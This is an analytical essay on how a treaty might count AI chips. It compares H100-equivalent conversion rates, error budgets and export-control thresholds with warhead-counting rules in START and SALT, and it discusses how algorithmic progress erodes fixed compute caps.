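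The party may also have an undeclared stock with a real capacity of H. If D is the level of capacity that the treaty exists to prevent, the cap works only if

r × L + H < D

In the earlier example, the rule counted each of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 H100-equivalents, although its measured performance was 2.8, which makes r about 1.22. Under a cap of 100,000 units, a party could therefore declare chips worth about 121,700 H100-equivalents. If it also hid 20,000, it would have about 141,700, and a treaty meant to keep every party below 150,000 would still work, with a margin of about 8,300. If it hid 30,000, it would have about 151,700, and the treaty would fail.

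Parties that know about an undercount can allow for it by lowering the cap. With 20,000 hidden, the highest safe cap in this example is

(150,000 − 20,000) ÷ 1.217 ≈ 106,800

They need only an upper bound on the ratio, not its exact value. If they knew only that r was below 1.5, they could set the cap at about 86,600. This caution would disadvantage a party whose chips the rule counted accurately, because it would be limited to about 86,600 real H100-equivalents, far below the level that worried anyone.

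Lowering the cap helps much less against hidden chips, because a party with 150,000 secret H100-equivalents would defeat this treaty even if the cap were zero.

An overcount cannot cause the budget to be exceeded in this way. If the rule credits every model with more than its true capacity, r is below one and the declared stock's true capacity is always less than the counted total. START I's overcounts of missile warheads were safe in the same sense.

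Random errors are much less dangerous than bias when there are many chips. The table below compares the two for chips that each count as one H100-equivalent. In the random case, the count for each chip is typically off by 10% but is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of chips. In the biased case, the rule undercounts every chip by 10%.

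| Chips | Typical random error in the total | Share of the total | Error from bias | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10% |

A conversion rate benefits less from this than the table suggests, because the same rate applies to every chip of a model. If a laboratory happens to measure a model 3% too low, every chip of that model is counted 3% too low, and the random measurement error becomes a bias in the total.

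Testing many models does not fully solve the problem either. A party under a cap has a reason to buy the models with the most favourable errors, even if the errors average zero across ten models, with some rates 3% too low and others 3% too high. The budget therefore has to use the largest ratio instead of the average.

### What the cap is for

An error of 1% in counting the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would amount to 202,000, enough for 12,625 clusters of 16, the largest size that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave unmonitored. Whether an error of that size matters depends on the purpose of the cap.

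If a cap is meant to keep rivals roughly equal, it could tolerate a very large error as long as all parties shared it. Suppose two parties each fill a cap of 5 million units with chips that the rule undercounts by the same proportion. At a ratio of 1.22, each really has 6.1 million, and neither has gained on the other. An error that favours one side is more dangerous, but even 202,000 hidden chips would give their owner an advantage of only about 4% over a rival with 5 million. That would break the treaty but, like the possible Russian excess in 2024, would have little effect on the balance between the parties.

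Another purpose would be to slow growth in the world's total stock of AI chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would let its governing council limit the number of AI chips made each year, so that owners could replace old chips and expand modestly but not stockpile. A constant percentage error does no harm here, because if the rule undercounts every chip by a fifth, 10% growth in the count still means 10% growth in real capacity.

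The error would matter if it fell mainly on new chips. If the existing 20.2 million were counted accurately, a 10% limit would allow 2.02 million more units in the next year. At a ratio of 1.22, these would really be 2.46 million H100-equivalents, and capacity would grow by 12.2%. Secret production equal to 1% of the world's stock would have a smaller effect, raising growth from 10% to 11%. If growth stayed at 11% a year, the stock would double in 6.6 years instead of 7.3. The treaty would still slow growth, though by less than its parties had agreed.

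Preventing any dangerous training run is much more demanding. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. Proposed limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ operations, in their draft, to 10²⁷. The table below shows how many H100-equivalents could reach each limit in two years, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed.

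| Limit on one training run | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in two years | Share of the world's 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 16 | 0.00008% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 160 | 0.0008% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 16,000 | 0.08% |

An error of 202,000 is more than 12 times the largest of these numbers. If 202,000 chips were in one place and worked together at the same rate, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 83 minutes.

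A cap on each party's total stock could not prevent such runs by itself. Under the strictest limit, D would be about 16 H100-equivalents, and the cap would have to be even lower, which no country with an AI industry would accept. A treaty with this purpose has to let parties keep their declared chips but monitor how those chips are used, as the draft would.

### The dispute over 16 chips

Scher and colleagues' threshold applies to any set of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in one place, work together on a task, or have a combined connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections. Three standard servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed the threshold and have to be in a declared facility. Smaller sets would be exempt from monitoring.

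The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise, since a lower one would be safer but harder to enforce. At the speeds assumed above, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also acknowledge that the threshold might have to fall to eight.

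Their plan for registering existing clusters comes close to the old test of detecting a violation in time to respond. It would deal with the largest clusters first, because they could reach the banned level soonest:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Days needed to reach 10²⁴ operations | Planned time of registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | Day 10 |
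| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

For most sizes, inspectors would register a cluster at about the time when it could first finish a banned run. The exception is a cluster of 100,000, which could finish within three hours. Inspectors would have to know about these sites before the agreement began, and Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies already do. (The draft's main text is stricter than this schedule and gives parties 120 days to declare every cluster above the threshold.)

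Nuclear treaties usually allow more time to react. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States would need many months to put extra warheads on its submarines, because each submarine would have to return to port. Another government could discover the work halfway through and still respond. A training run on a large hidden cluster could finish before anyone noticed.

An online commenter on the proposal objected that a threshold of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations without causing a catastrophe, so the commenter took that as the level to prevent. At half of their 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about 1,980 years to perform that many operations. Even if better algorithms made training ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years, so the commenter suggested 64 as the threshold.

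One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of training limit, since 5 × 10²⁶ is 500 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. The drafter also thought the calculation should use 8-bit numbers, which would double the speed and reduce the 1,980 years to about 1,000.

The two sides therefore accept much the same arithmetic but disagree about D. If training is safe up to the size of the largest existing runs, a threshold of 16 is far stricter than it needs to be for any single cluster. If the danger could begin soon after 10²⁴, 64 is too many, because a cluster of that size would reach the limit in about six months. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They set it slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier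 in 2025. Their choice is a judgment about risk that measuring chips more accurately would not settle.

Baker's study of nuclear verification considers only AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, which implies a much larger D. If the danger began at 5,000 chips, inspectors could miss more than 300 clusters of 16 and the treaty would still be effective. Baker concludes that the main foreseeable problems of verification could become as manageable as they were in nuclear arms control. That conclusion applies to a limit of this kind and does not show that inspectors could find 16 chips.

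Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that they often could not. As the computing needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of declared chips or the tracking of new ones.

The objection and the reply both understate the risk by treating each cluster separately. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that clusters below the 16-chip threshold could together exceed the draft's training limit. Scher and Thiergart have the same worry about scattered data centres, and think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster of 5,000. H in the error budget therefore has to include all of a party's unmonitored chips, not just those in its largest hidden cluster.

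This makes records and informants more important than satellite searches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programmes and checks on who has held each chip since it left the factory could still work when clusters are small. A very scattered project would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might report it.

The hidden stock may already be too large for the strictest purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Many of these may belong to companies that would declare them under a treaty. But even if only 1% of the lower figure stayed hidden, those 1,000 chips could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days.

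An inaccurate conversion rate would do much less damage under such a treaty, because inspectors would be watching what the declared chips did. It would hardly matter if a monitored data centre counted as 23,000 H100-equivalents but really had 28,000. The rate would matter mainly for groups of chips close to the monitoring threshold. Six TPUv7s at 2.3 each would count as 13.8 and stay outside monitoring, although their tested capacity in the earlier example would be 16.8. They would reach the banned level in 696 days instead of 731.

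## Who gains from the choice of unit and conversion rate

A counting rule can keep the total within safe bounds and still favour one party. Under a cap, a party gains when the rule counts its weapons or chips at less than they are worth, because it can then hold more of them. In the START I talks, it was easy to see that the bomber discount would probably favour the United States. Norris and Cochran noted that the country had the larger bomber force and expected it to keep an advantage in warheads under the treaty.

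It is harder to tell who gained from New START, which counted each bomber as one warhead. In July 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that if either side gained from this rule, it was the United States, because it had more nuclear-capable bombers. By Ford's figures, however, Russia had more, with 79 to the United States' 60. At full load, the American bombers could have carried 1,136 weapons and the Russian ones at most 1,264, so the two sides' uncounted capacity was similar. But by Kristensen's estimate of the weapons actually available, Russia had nearly twice as many uncounted weapons as the United States.

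Russia may also have gained from the inaccurate bomber count. A fuller count would probably have led the United States to take more warheads off its submarine missiles, increasing the number it could later put back. A Russian planner who feared those missiles more than bombers could have preferred the inaccurate rule. This is conjecture about motives, but it fits Russia's general preference in the talks for limiting launchers rather than removing warheads from them.

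The US Navy tried to have each Trident II missile count as six warheads instead of eight so that it could keep its missiles. The lower count would also have left room for more warheads on land-based missiles. START I allowed 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles. With 21 submarines, a count of eight left 868 for land-based missiles, and a count of six would have left 1,876.

The Soviet Union had little reason to accept that change, but the Navy's proposal to exempt launch tubes for submarines in overhaul could have benefited both sides. Norris and Cochran reported that Soviet negotiators had agreed to exempt between 48 and 72 tubes. An exemption of 72 tubes could have covered up to four Soviet submarines as well as three American ones.

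### The H100 and the H20

For AI chips, the choice of unit can matter more than any measurement error. One example is Nvidia's H20, a cut-down version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

The H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. The Institute for Progress lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports the same gap, stating from Nvidia's figures that the H100 is 6.68 times as fast as the H20.

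The H20 has more memory, however, and the memory is faster:

| | H100 | H20 | One H20 in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 1.20 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 1.19 |

Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s. That would lower the last ratio to 1.11, but the table uses Nvidia's own figure.

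Suppose a treaty capped each party at 100,000 H100-equivalents, measured by TPP. A party could fill its cap with 100,000 H100s or with

100,000 × 15,824 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 668,000 H20s

Both fleets would have the same rated arithmetic speed, but the H20s would have as much memory and memory bandwidth as about 800,000 H100s. At the Institute for Progress's price of roughly $12,000 each, the H20s would cost about $8 billion.

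Memory bandwidth matters because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, the H100 takes about 20.9 milliseconds to read them all and the H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic for one token, roughly two operations per weight, takes 0.07 milliseconds on the H100 and 0.47 on the H20. The H20 therefore finishes each token sooner, although its arithmetic takes almost seven times as long.

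This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them but repeats the arithmetic for each. In this simple calculation, the H100 becomes faster above about 44 simultaneous users. The calculation leaves out the stored record of each conversation, which the chip must also read and keep in memory. After loading the weights, the H20 has 26 GB left for these records and the H100 only 10 GB.

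The Institute for Progress says that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a trained model). It takes this figure from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), which was published before the H20 entered mass production. The figure is close to the difference in bandwidth between the two chips. If it holds across a whole fleet, 668,000 H20s could do the inference work of about 800,000 H100s while counting as 100,000 H100s.

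The H200 and the H100 have the same logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), so TPP rates the H200 as almost exactly one H100. But the H200 has 1.76 times the memory and 1.43 times the bandwidth, and Nvidia says it runs the Llama 2 70B model 1.9 times as fast and the older GPT-3 1.6 times as fast. These are the manufacturer's own claims, but they suggest that TPP can miss a large improvement in inference, and that neither memory capacity nor bandwidth predicts the improvement exactly.

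### Two parties with different chips

Suppose party A has 100,000 H100s and party B has 300,000 H20s. The table gives each fleet in H100-equivalents, except in the first row:

| Unit | Party A | Party B | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 300,000 | 75% |
| TPP | 100,000 | 44,900 | 31% |
| Memory capacity | 100,000 | 360,000 | 78% |
| Memory bandwidth | 100,000 | 358,000 | 78% |

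Under a cap of 100,000 units each, A is at its limit whichever unit the treaty uses. B can buy another 368,000 H20s if the unit is TPP, but has to give up about 216,000 of the chips it already has if the unit is memory bandwidth.

B's negotiators would therefore argue for TPP and A's for bandwidth. Both could defend their choice on technical grounds, since training depends mostly on arithmetic speed and inference often depends on memory. Verification does not determine which unit to use, just as it did not determine how many warheads to attribute to each bomber under New START.

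The numbers in this example are invented, but the real ones can be larger. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress described orders by the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth at least $16 billion. Those chips would have counted as about 200,000 H100s by TPP and about 1.6 million by memory bandwidth.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's newest

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has made the same kind of trade-off between arithmetic and memory. Epoch AI describes two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 that share a logic die. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and is better suited to generating the reply.

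The table below converts these chips and two of Nvidia's into H100 equivalents. The B300 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) lists its memory as 288 GB.

| Chip | By arithmetic speed | By memory capacity | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.3 (8-bit) or 3.4 (4-bit) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
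| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (144 GB) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A TPP rule would count the two Ascend chips as equal, although the 950DT has 2.5 times the bandwidth. The choice of unit also changes how Huawei's total output compares with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei would make about a quarter as many. Measured by arithmetic speed, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million).

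Huawei's share by memory bandwidth is between its shares by arithmetic speed and by chip count. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the mix of chip models, Huawei's chips have as much total bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total. A Chinese negotiator who wanted Huawei's chips to use up as little of a cap as possible would therefore prefer a limit on arithmetic speed to one on bandwidth, and would strongly oppose counting chips one for one.

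Counting by published specifications may also overrate Huawei's chips, which would put their owner at a disadvantage under a cap. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H200's processing power about 32% above that of the older Ascend 910C, which makes the 910C worth about 0.76 of an H100. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100. If the lower figure is right, a party that filled a cap of 100,000 H100 equivalents with 910Cs would have the capacity of only about 79,000 H100s. Counting by bandwidth would increase the shortfall, since it would rate each 910C at about 0.96 of an H100.

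Nvidia's B300 raises a different problem, because it is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while most chips are only twice as fast. Its TPP is 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits. American export rules would use the higher score, and Epoch AI's H100-equivalent would use the lower one. A cap of 10 million units would allow 4.4 million B300s at the 8-bit rate and 2.9 million at the 4-bit rate.

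The United States has far more Blackwell chips than China, so it would gain from rating them at 8 bits, which gives a lower count than 4 bits. The choice also affects estimates of the US lead. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress calculated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if Blackwells were rated at 8 bits, and 49 times as much at 4 bits.

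Neither rate is clearly correct. At the time, the institute knew of no frontier company that used 4-bit arithmetic for large training runs, though some were exploring it for inference. The 4-bit rate would therefore have overcounted a B300 used for training, while the 8-bit rate might undercount one in a data centre that had adopted 4-bit arithmetic. The choice of rate would also affect manufacturers. By 8-bit speed, Google's TPUv7 and the B300 each count as 2.3 H100s. If the 4-bit rate applied only to the B300, a buyer with limited room under a cap would have a reason to choose Google's chip.

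### Chips designed around a threshold

Companies also change their products to suit the rule. The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 for China, a version of its A100 with the links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D.

Nvidia did the same with the H800, a modified H100 that it announced in March 2023. The US government halted exports that October, after the chip had been on sale for nearly seven months. According to the Institute for Progress, DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Nvidia had weakened one feature of the chip to satisfy the rule, but this did not prevent its customers from training a model near the frontier.

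In October 2023 the United States dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Chips as dense as the H20 needed a licence if their TPP was 2,400 or more. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed one if their density was 3.2 or more. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below both thresholds. Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Nvidia also gave the H20 links of 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's, since the new rule no longer limited link speed.

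Nvidia broke no rule with these designs, and a treaty cap would encourage similar ones. A company facing an export threshold wants to make the most useful chip that falls below it, while its customers under a cap would want the most useful work from each counted unit. Manufacturers would therefore have a reason to add memory to slower chips if the unit were TPP, or to increase arithmetic speed if it were memory bandwidth.

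In its January 2026 rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security instead set the limits on total processing performance and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) around existing products, citing Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to the rule's summary, a chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. This makes it much harder for a company to design a new chip to fit the limits.

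### The 50% limit on H200 exports

The January 2026 rule also caps export volume. For each chip model, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP that the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since sales began.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*, by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, works out what this allows. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumes that 85% went to American customers:

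2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

The rule is written in TPP, but the unit doesn't affect this number. The limit compares each chip model only with itself, so half the TPP is half the chips. China could therefore buy chips equal to 850,000 H100s by TPP, 1.2 million by memory bandwidth or 1.5 million by memory capacity.

The unit would matter if a future rule counted different chip models against a single limit. A limit equal to the total processing performance (TPP) of 850,000 H200s would allow 5.7 million H20s, which together have more than five times the memory bandwidth of the H200s.

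Under the present rule, who gains depends more on the choice of baseline, because a company's allowance is based on its past American sales. By CNAS's figures, AMD could sell China MI325Xs equivalent to about 41,000 H200s, less than a twentieth of Nvidia's allowance, and a new company with no American customers could sell none. American buyers had largely switched to newer chips by early 2025, so CNAS expected the H200 allowance to grow little. If the government licensed every model that met the technical limits, the total would rise to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

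CNAS expected China's own production in 2026 to equal 390,000 H200s. By that estimate, the allowance would let China import more than twice as much computing power as it made. Epoch AI's later estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei alone would make imports and domestic production about equal. Part of the difference comes from Huawei's 950PR chip, which probably uses a more ordinary kind of memory. CNAS relied partly on a forecast that assumed a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would hold back production.

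CNAS also doubts that the limit is firm, because the administration can change the rule or approve exports above it at any time. A treaty cap would be harder to change, so a favourable baseline would be more valuable to whoever secured it.

### What counts as one GPU

Even a count of chips depends on a definition that the manufacturer can change. Since Blackwell, Nvidia's main AI chips have had two large logic dies joined in one package. Nvidia at first counted each package as one GPU, so it called a rack with 72 packages an "NVL72".

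In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "Blackwell was named wrong", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. The company planned to count dies instead of packages from the next generation, Rubin, so a Rubin rack with 72 packages would be called an "NVL144". Patel and colleagues complained that this would be "annoying for everyone to understand". In 2026 Nvidia went back to counting packages, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia renamed the Rubin rack NVL72. James's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* also lists 72 Rubin GPUs per rack.

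Under a treaty that capped "GPUs" without defining the word, the same rack could have counted as 72 in one year and 144 in another. A table of conversion rates would avoid this problem only if it stated whether each rate applied to a die or a package. Even then, a chip's model name might not be enough to identify the right rate. In the same 2025 article, Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia planned to use the name B300 for both a one-die and a two-die version. An inspector who applied the two-die rate to both would have counted the one-die version at double its value.

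### States, chip makers and users

The choice of unit affects governments differently from the companies they regulate. An American fleet of B300s would count about the same by 8-bit speed as by memory bandwidth, with each chip equal to 2.3 or 2.4 H100s. A Chinese fleet with many H20s would count eight times as much by bandwidth as by TPP. China therefore has more at stake in the choice between TPP and bandwidth, while for the United States the choice between 4-bit and 8-bit speed matters more.

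A conversion rate affects how attractive each chip is to a customer near its cap. Under a TPP cap, H20s would provide about eight times as much memory bandwidth per counted unit as H100s, 950DTs about 2.4 times as much, and 950PRs slightly less. Huawei would want to sell more 950DTs, but the fast memory they need is scarce in China. Nvidia has much better access to such memory, so a rule that seemed to favour Chinese chip owners could still favour an American manufacturer. Manufacturers would also have a reason to lobby for lower rates for their own chips, as the US Navy did for its missiles.

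Within a country, a TPP cap would restrict companies that train models more than those that mainly run them, because companies that run models could switch to chips with more memory per unit of TPP. Among the chips compared here, a bandwidth cap would leave companies less to gain by switching. A company that wanted the most arithmetic for its bandwidth could use B300s with 4-bit numbers, but it would gain only about 43% over H100s. In the error budget for a cap, the ratio r would therefore be about 8 for a TPP cap meant to limit inference and about 1.4 for a bandwidth cap meant to limit training.

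Governments might accept the larger error on purpose. A TPP cap would suit those that feared new, more capable models but wanted existing ones to stay widely available, because it would restrict training while leaving room for commercial services. The bomber discount was defended on similar grounds, that slower weapons were less dangerous. No source discussed here proposes such a rule for chips.

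Inference may not be so separate from training. The Institute for Progress notes that developers use it to generate training data and in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. H20s can also do ordinary training, though each chip is slow. The institute thinks Tencent probably trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, and estimates that this would have taken fewer than 2,700 of them four to nine months.

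## Whether a count keeps its meaning as chips and software improve

A conversion rate that suits every party when a treaty begins can be badly wrong a few years later, because weapons and chips change while the rate stays fixed. This happened in arms treaties, with rates becoming too high in some cases and too low in others.

### Drift in the arms treaties

START I's count of American warheads went from too low to too high. In 1990, Norris and Cochran expected the United States to keep about 9,000 strategic warheads under a limit of 6,000, so the count would miss a third of them. By Pifer's figures for July 2009, the American count was more than 5,900, about 2.7 times the 2,200 warheads actually deployed, and Russia's count was too high by nearly half.

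The main cause was that the United States had taken many warheads off its missiles. START I gave credit for only some of these removals, so a Trident II missile still counted as eight warheads. At that rate, the 336 Trident missiles that Pifer expected the country to keep would have counted as 2,688 warheads, more than its entire deployed force. Russia left fewer warhead places empty. Kristensen wrote in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that the first figures published under New START more or less confirmed an old suspicion that Russia normally filled its missiles to capacity.

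Those figures also contained a smaller American overcount. They listed 882 deployed missiles and bombers, of which 738 were missiles, so Kristensen concluded that the other 144 were bombers. Only about 60 of these had nuclear missions. The other 84, which he called "phantom" bombers, counted because they still had some nuclear equipment. They added 84 warheads to the total, which partly offset an undercount, since the treaty counted 144 bomber weapons when up to 300 were at the bases.

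START I lasted despite its overcounts because they threatened neither side. Inspectors checked that missiles carried no more warheads than their listed number, so an error in the missile count could only mean that the other side had fewer warheads than counted. Overcounting left the overcounted party less room under the treaty's limit. By the treaty's count, the United States could have added fewer than 100 warheads in 2009, but it was reducing its forces and didn't need to add any.

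The SALT launcher limits drifted in the more dangerous direction. Norris and Cochran calculated that the two sides added over 13,000 strategic warheads in the 18 years after they signed SALT I in 1972. By 1990 they had 23,300 between them, more than double the 1972 total, after growth of about 5% a year. The launcher count remained accurate, but a silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or ten, and both sides had switched to missiles with several. This was partly their choice, because they had set the limits largely to fit weapons they already planned to build.

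### Why chips drift towards an undercount

AI chips resemble SALT's launchers more than START I's missiles. An H100 will perform as many operations per second in five years as it does today, so its conversion rate will still describe its speed correctly. But the amount of AI development those operations allow will change. A START I missile had a known maximum load, whereas a chip has no known maximum because nobody knows the best possible way to train a model.

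If a treaty counts in H100-equivalents, the meaning of the count drifts because people change how they use the chips, not because the chips get faster. A faster chip counts as more units. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, which would make it cheaper to reach a cap but would not raise the cap.

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. A developer can apply a new method in its next training run, on chips it already owns and has declared.

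Better inference software takes effect even faster, since the same chips can serve more users as soon as the operator installs it. Epoch AI's comparison of agent capacity with computing speed implies that each H100-equivalent could run about 1.8 times as many AI agents a year later. Some of that gain may come from faster memory in newer chips rather than from software.

A third cause is lower-precision arithmetic. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the online forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while older chips are usually only twice as fast. If a treaty rated every chip by its 16-bit speed and all owners then switched to 8-bit training, an H100 would become 2 times as fast and a Rubin chip 4.4 times as fast, so the rule would undercount Rubin chips by a factor of 2.2 relative to H100s. The American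 export-control score avoids this undercount by using each chip's best result at any bit length. The effect is also limited because developers can't keep shortening numbers indefinitely.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods which need less communication between chips would let developers train models on scattered hardware and consumer graphics cards. A cap on each party's total would still count the scattered AI chips correctly, but it would leave out the consumer cards. These methods would do more damage to a rule that exempts small groups of chips, or gives them a lower conversion rate, on the grounds that their connections are too slow for large training runs.

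### How fast the gap could grow

How quickly training methods improve is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the factor at about six.

Researchers express such gains as effective training compute, meaning the amount of computation that the old methods would have needed for the same result. If methods improve by a factor g each year, the effective compute available from a fixed stock of chips after t years is

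effective compute = original compute × gᵗ

At sixfold growth a year, a fixed cap would therefore permit 6² = 36 times as much effective training compute after two years. The table applies both estimates to a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents and shows how many chips would be needed to match, in the same time, a training run that took 100,000 at the start.

| Years | Effective size of the cap, at threefold a year | Effective size of the cap, at sixfold a year | Chips needed for the same result, at threefold | Chips needed for the same result, at sixfold |
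|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 900,000 | 3.6 million | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 21.6 million | 3,700 | 460 |

After three years of sixfold annual gains, 100,000 chips would be able to do more than the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 could do with the original methods. Under SALT, by comparison, the warhead total took 18 years to slightly more than double.

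These figures depend on the sixfold estimate, which concerns the training computation needed to reach a given level on a single scale. Ho and colleagues built the scale by combining the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, which let them compare models that had no test in common. The estimate does not cover the computation needed to run a model, and a model that scores higher is not necessarily more dangerous by the same amount.

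The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the past improvement to methods that help more at larger scales, such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It concludes that developers may need ever more computation to benefit from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by four in a run of 10²⁵. If real methods behave like this, small clusters would gain less than the table suggests.

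A cap might also slow the research behind these gains, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, halving the chips available for research while keeping labour the same would slow progress by about 27%. A sixfold yearly gain would become about 3.7-fold, and a fixed cap would still permit nearly 14 times as much effective compute after two years. Scher and Thiergart note, however, that AI systems may take over much of this research and speed it up.

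### What the AI companies disclosed in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave new evidence that the number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to its capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. 10,000 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days.

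Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had supported that number as a starting point in a California law but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. A threshold on one training run differs from a cap on chips, but both lose their meaning when developers need less computation for the same result.

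Nesov points out that Anthropic's figures cover only "most" of the year's models, so they do not show that every frontier model needs so little compute. He guesses that the company's largest models used more. He estimates that one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could reproduce it with 10²⁶. A threefold saving would be a serious problem for a fixed cap, but very small clusters still could not train the strongest models.

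Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, after pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

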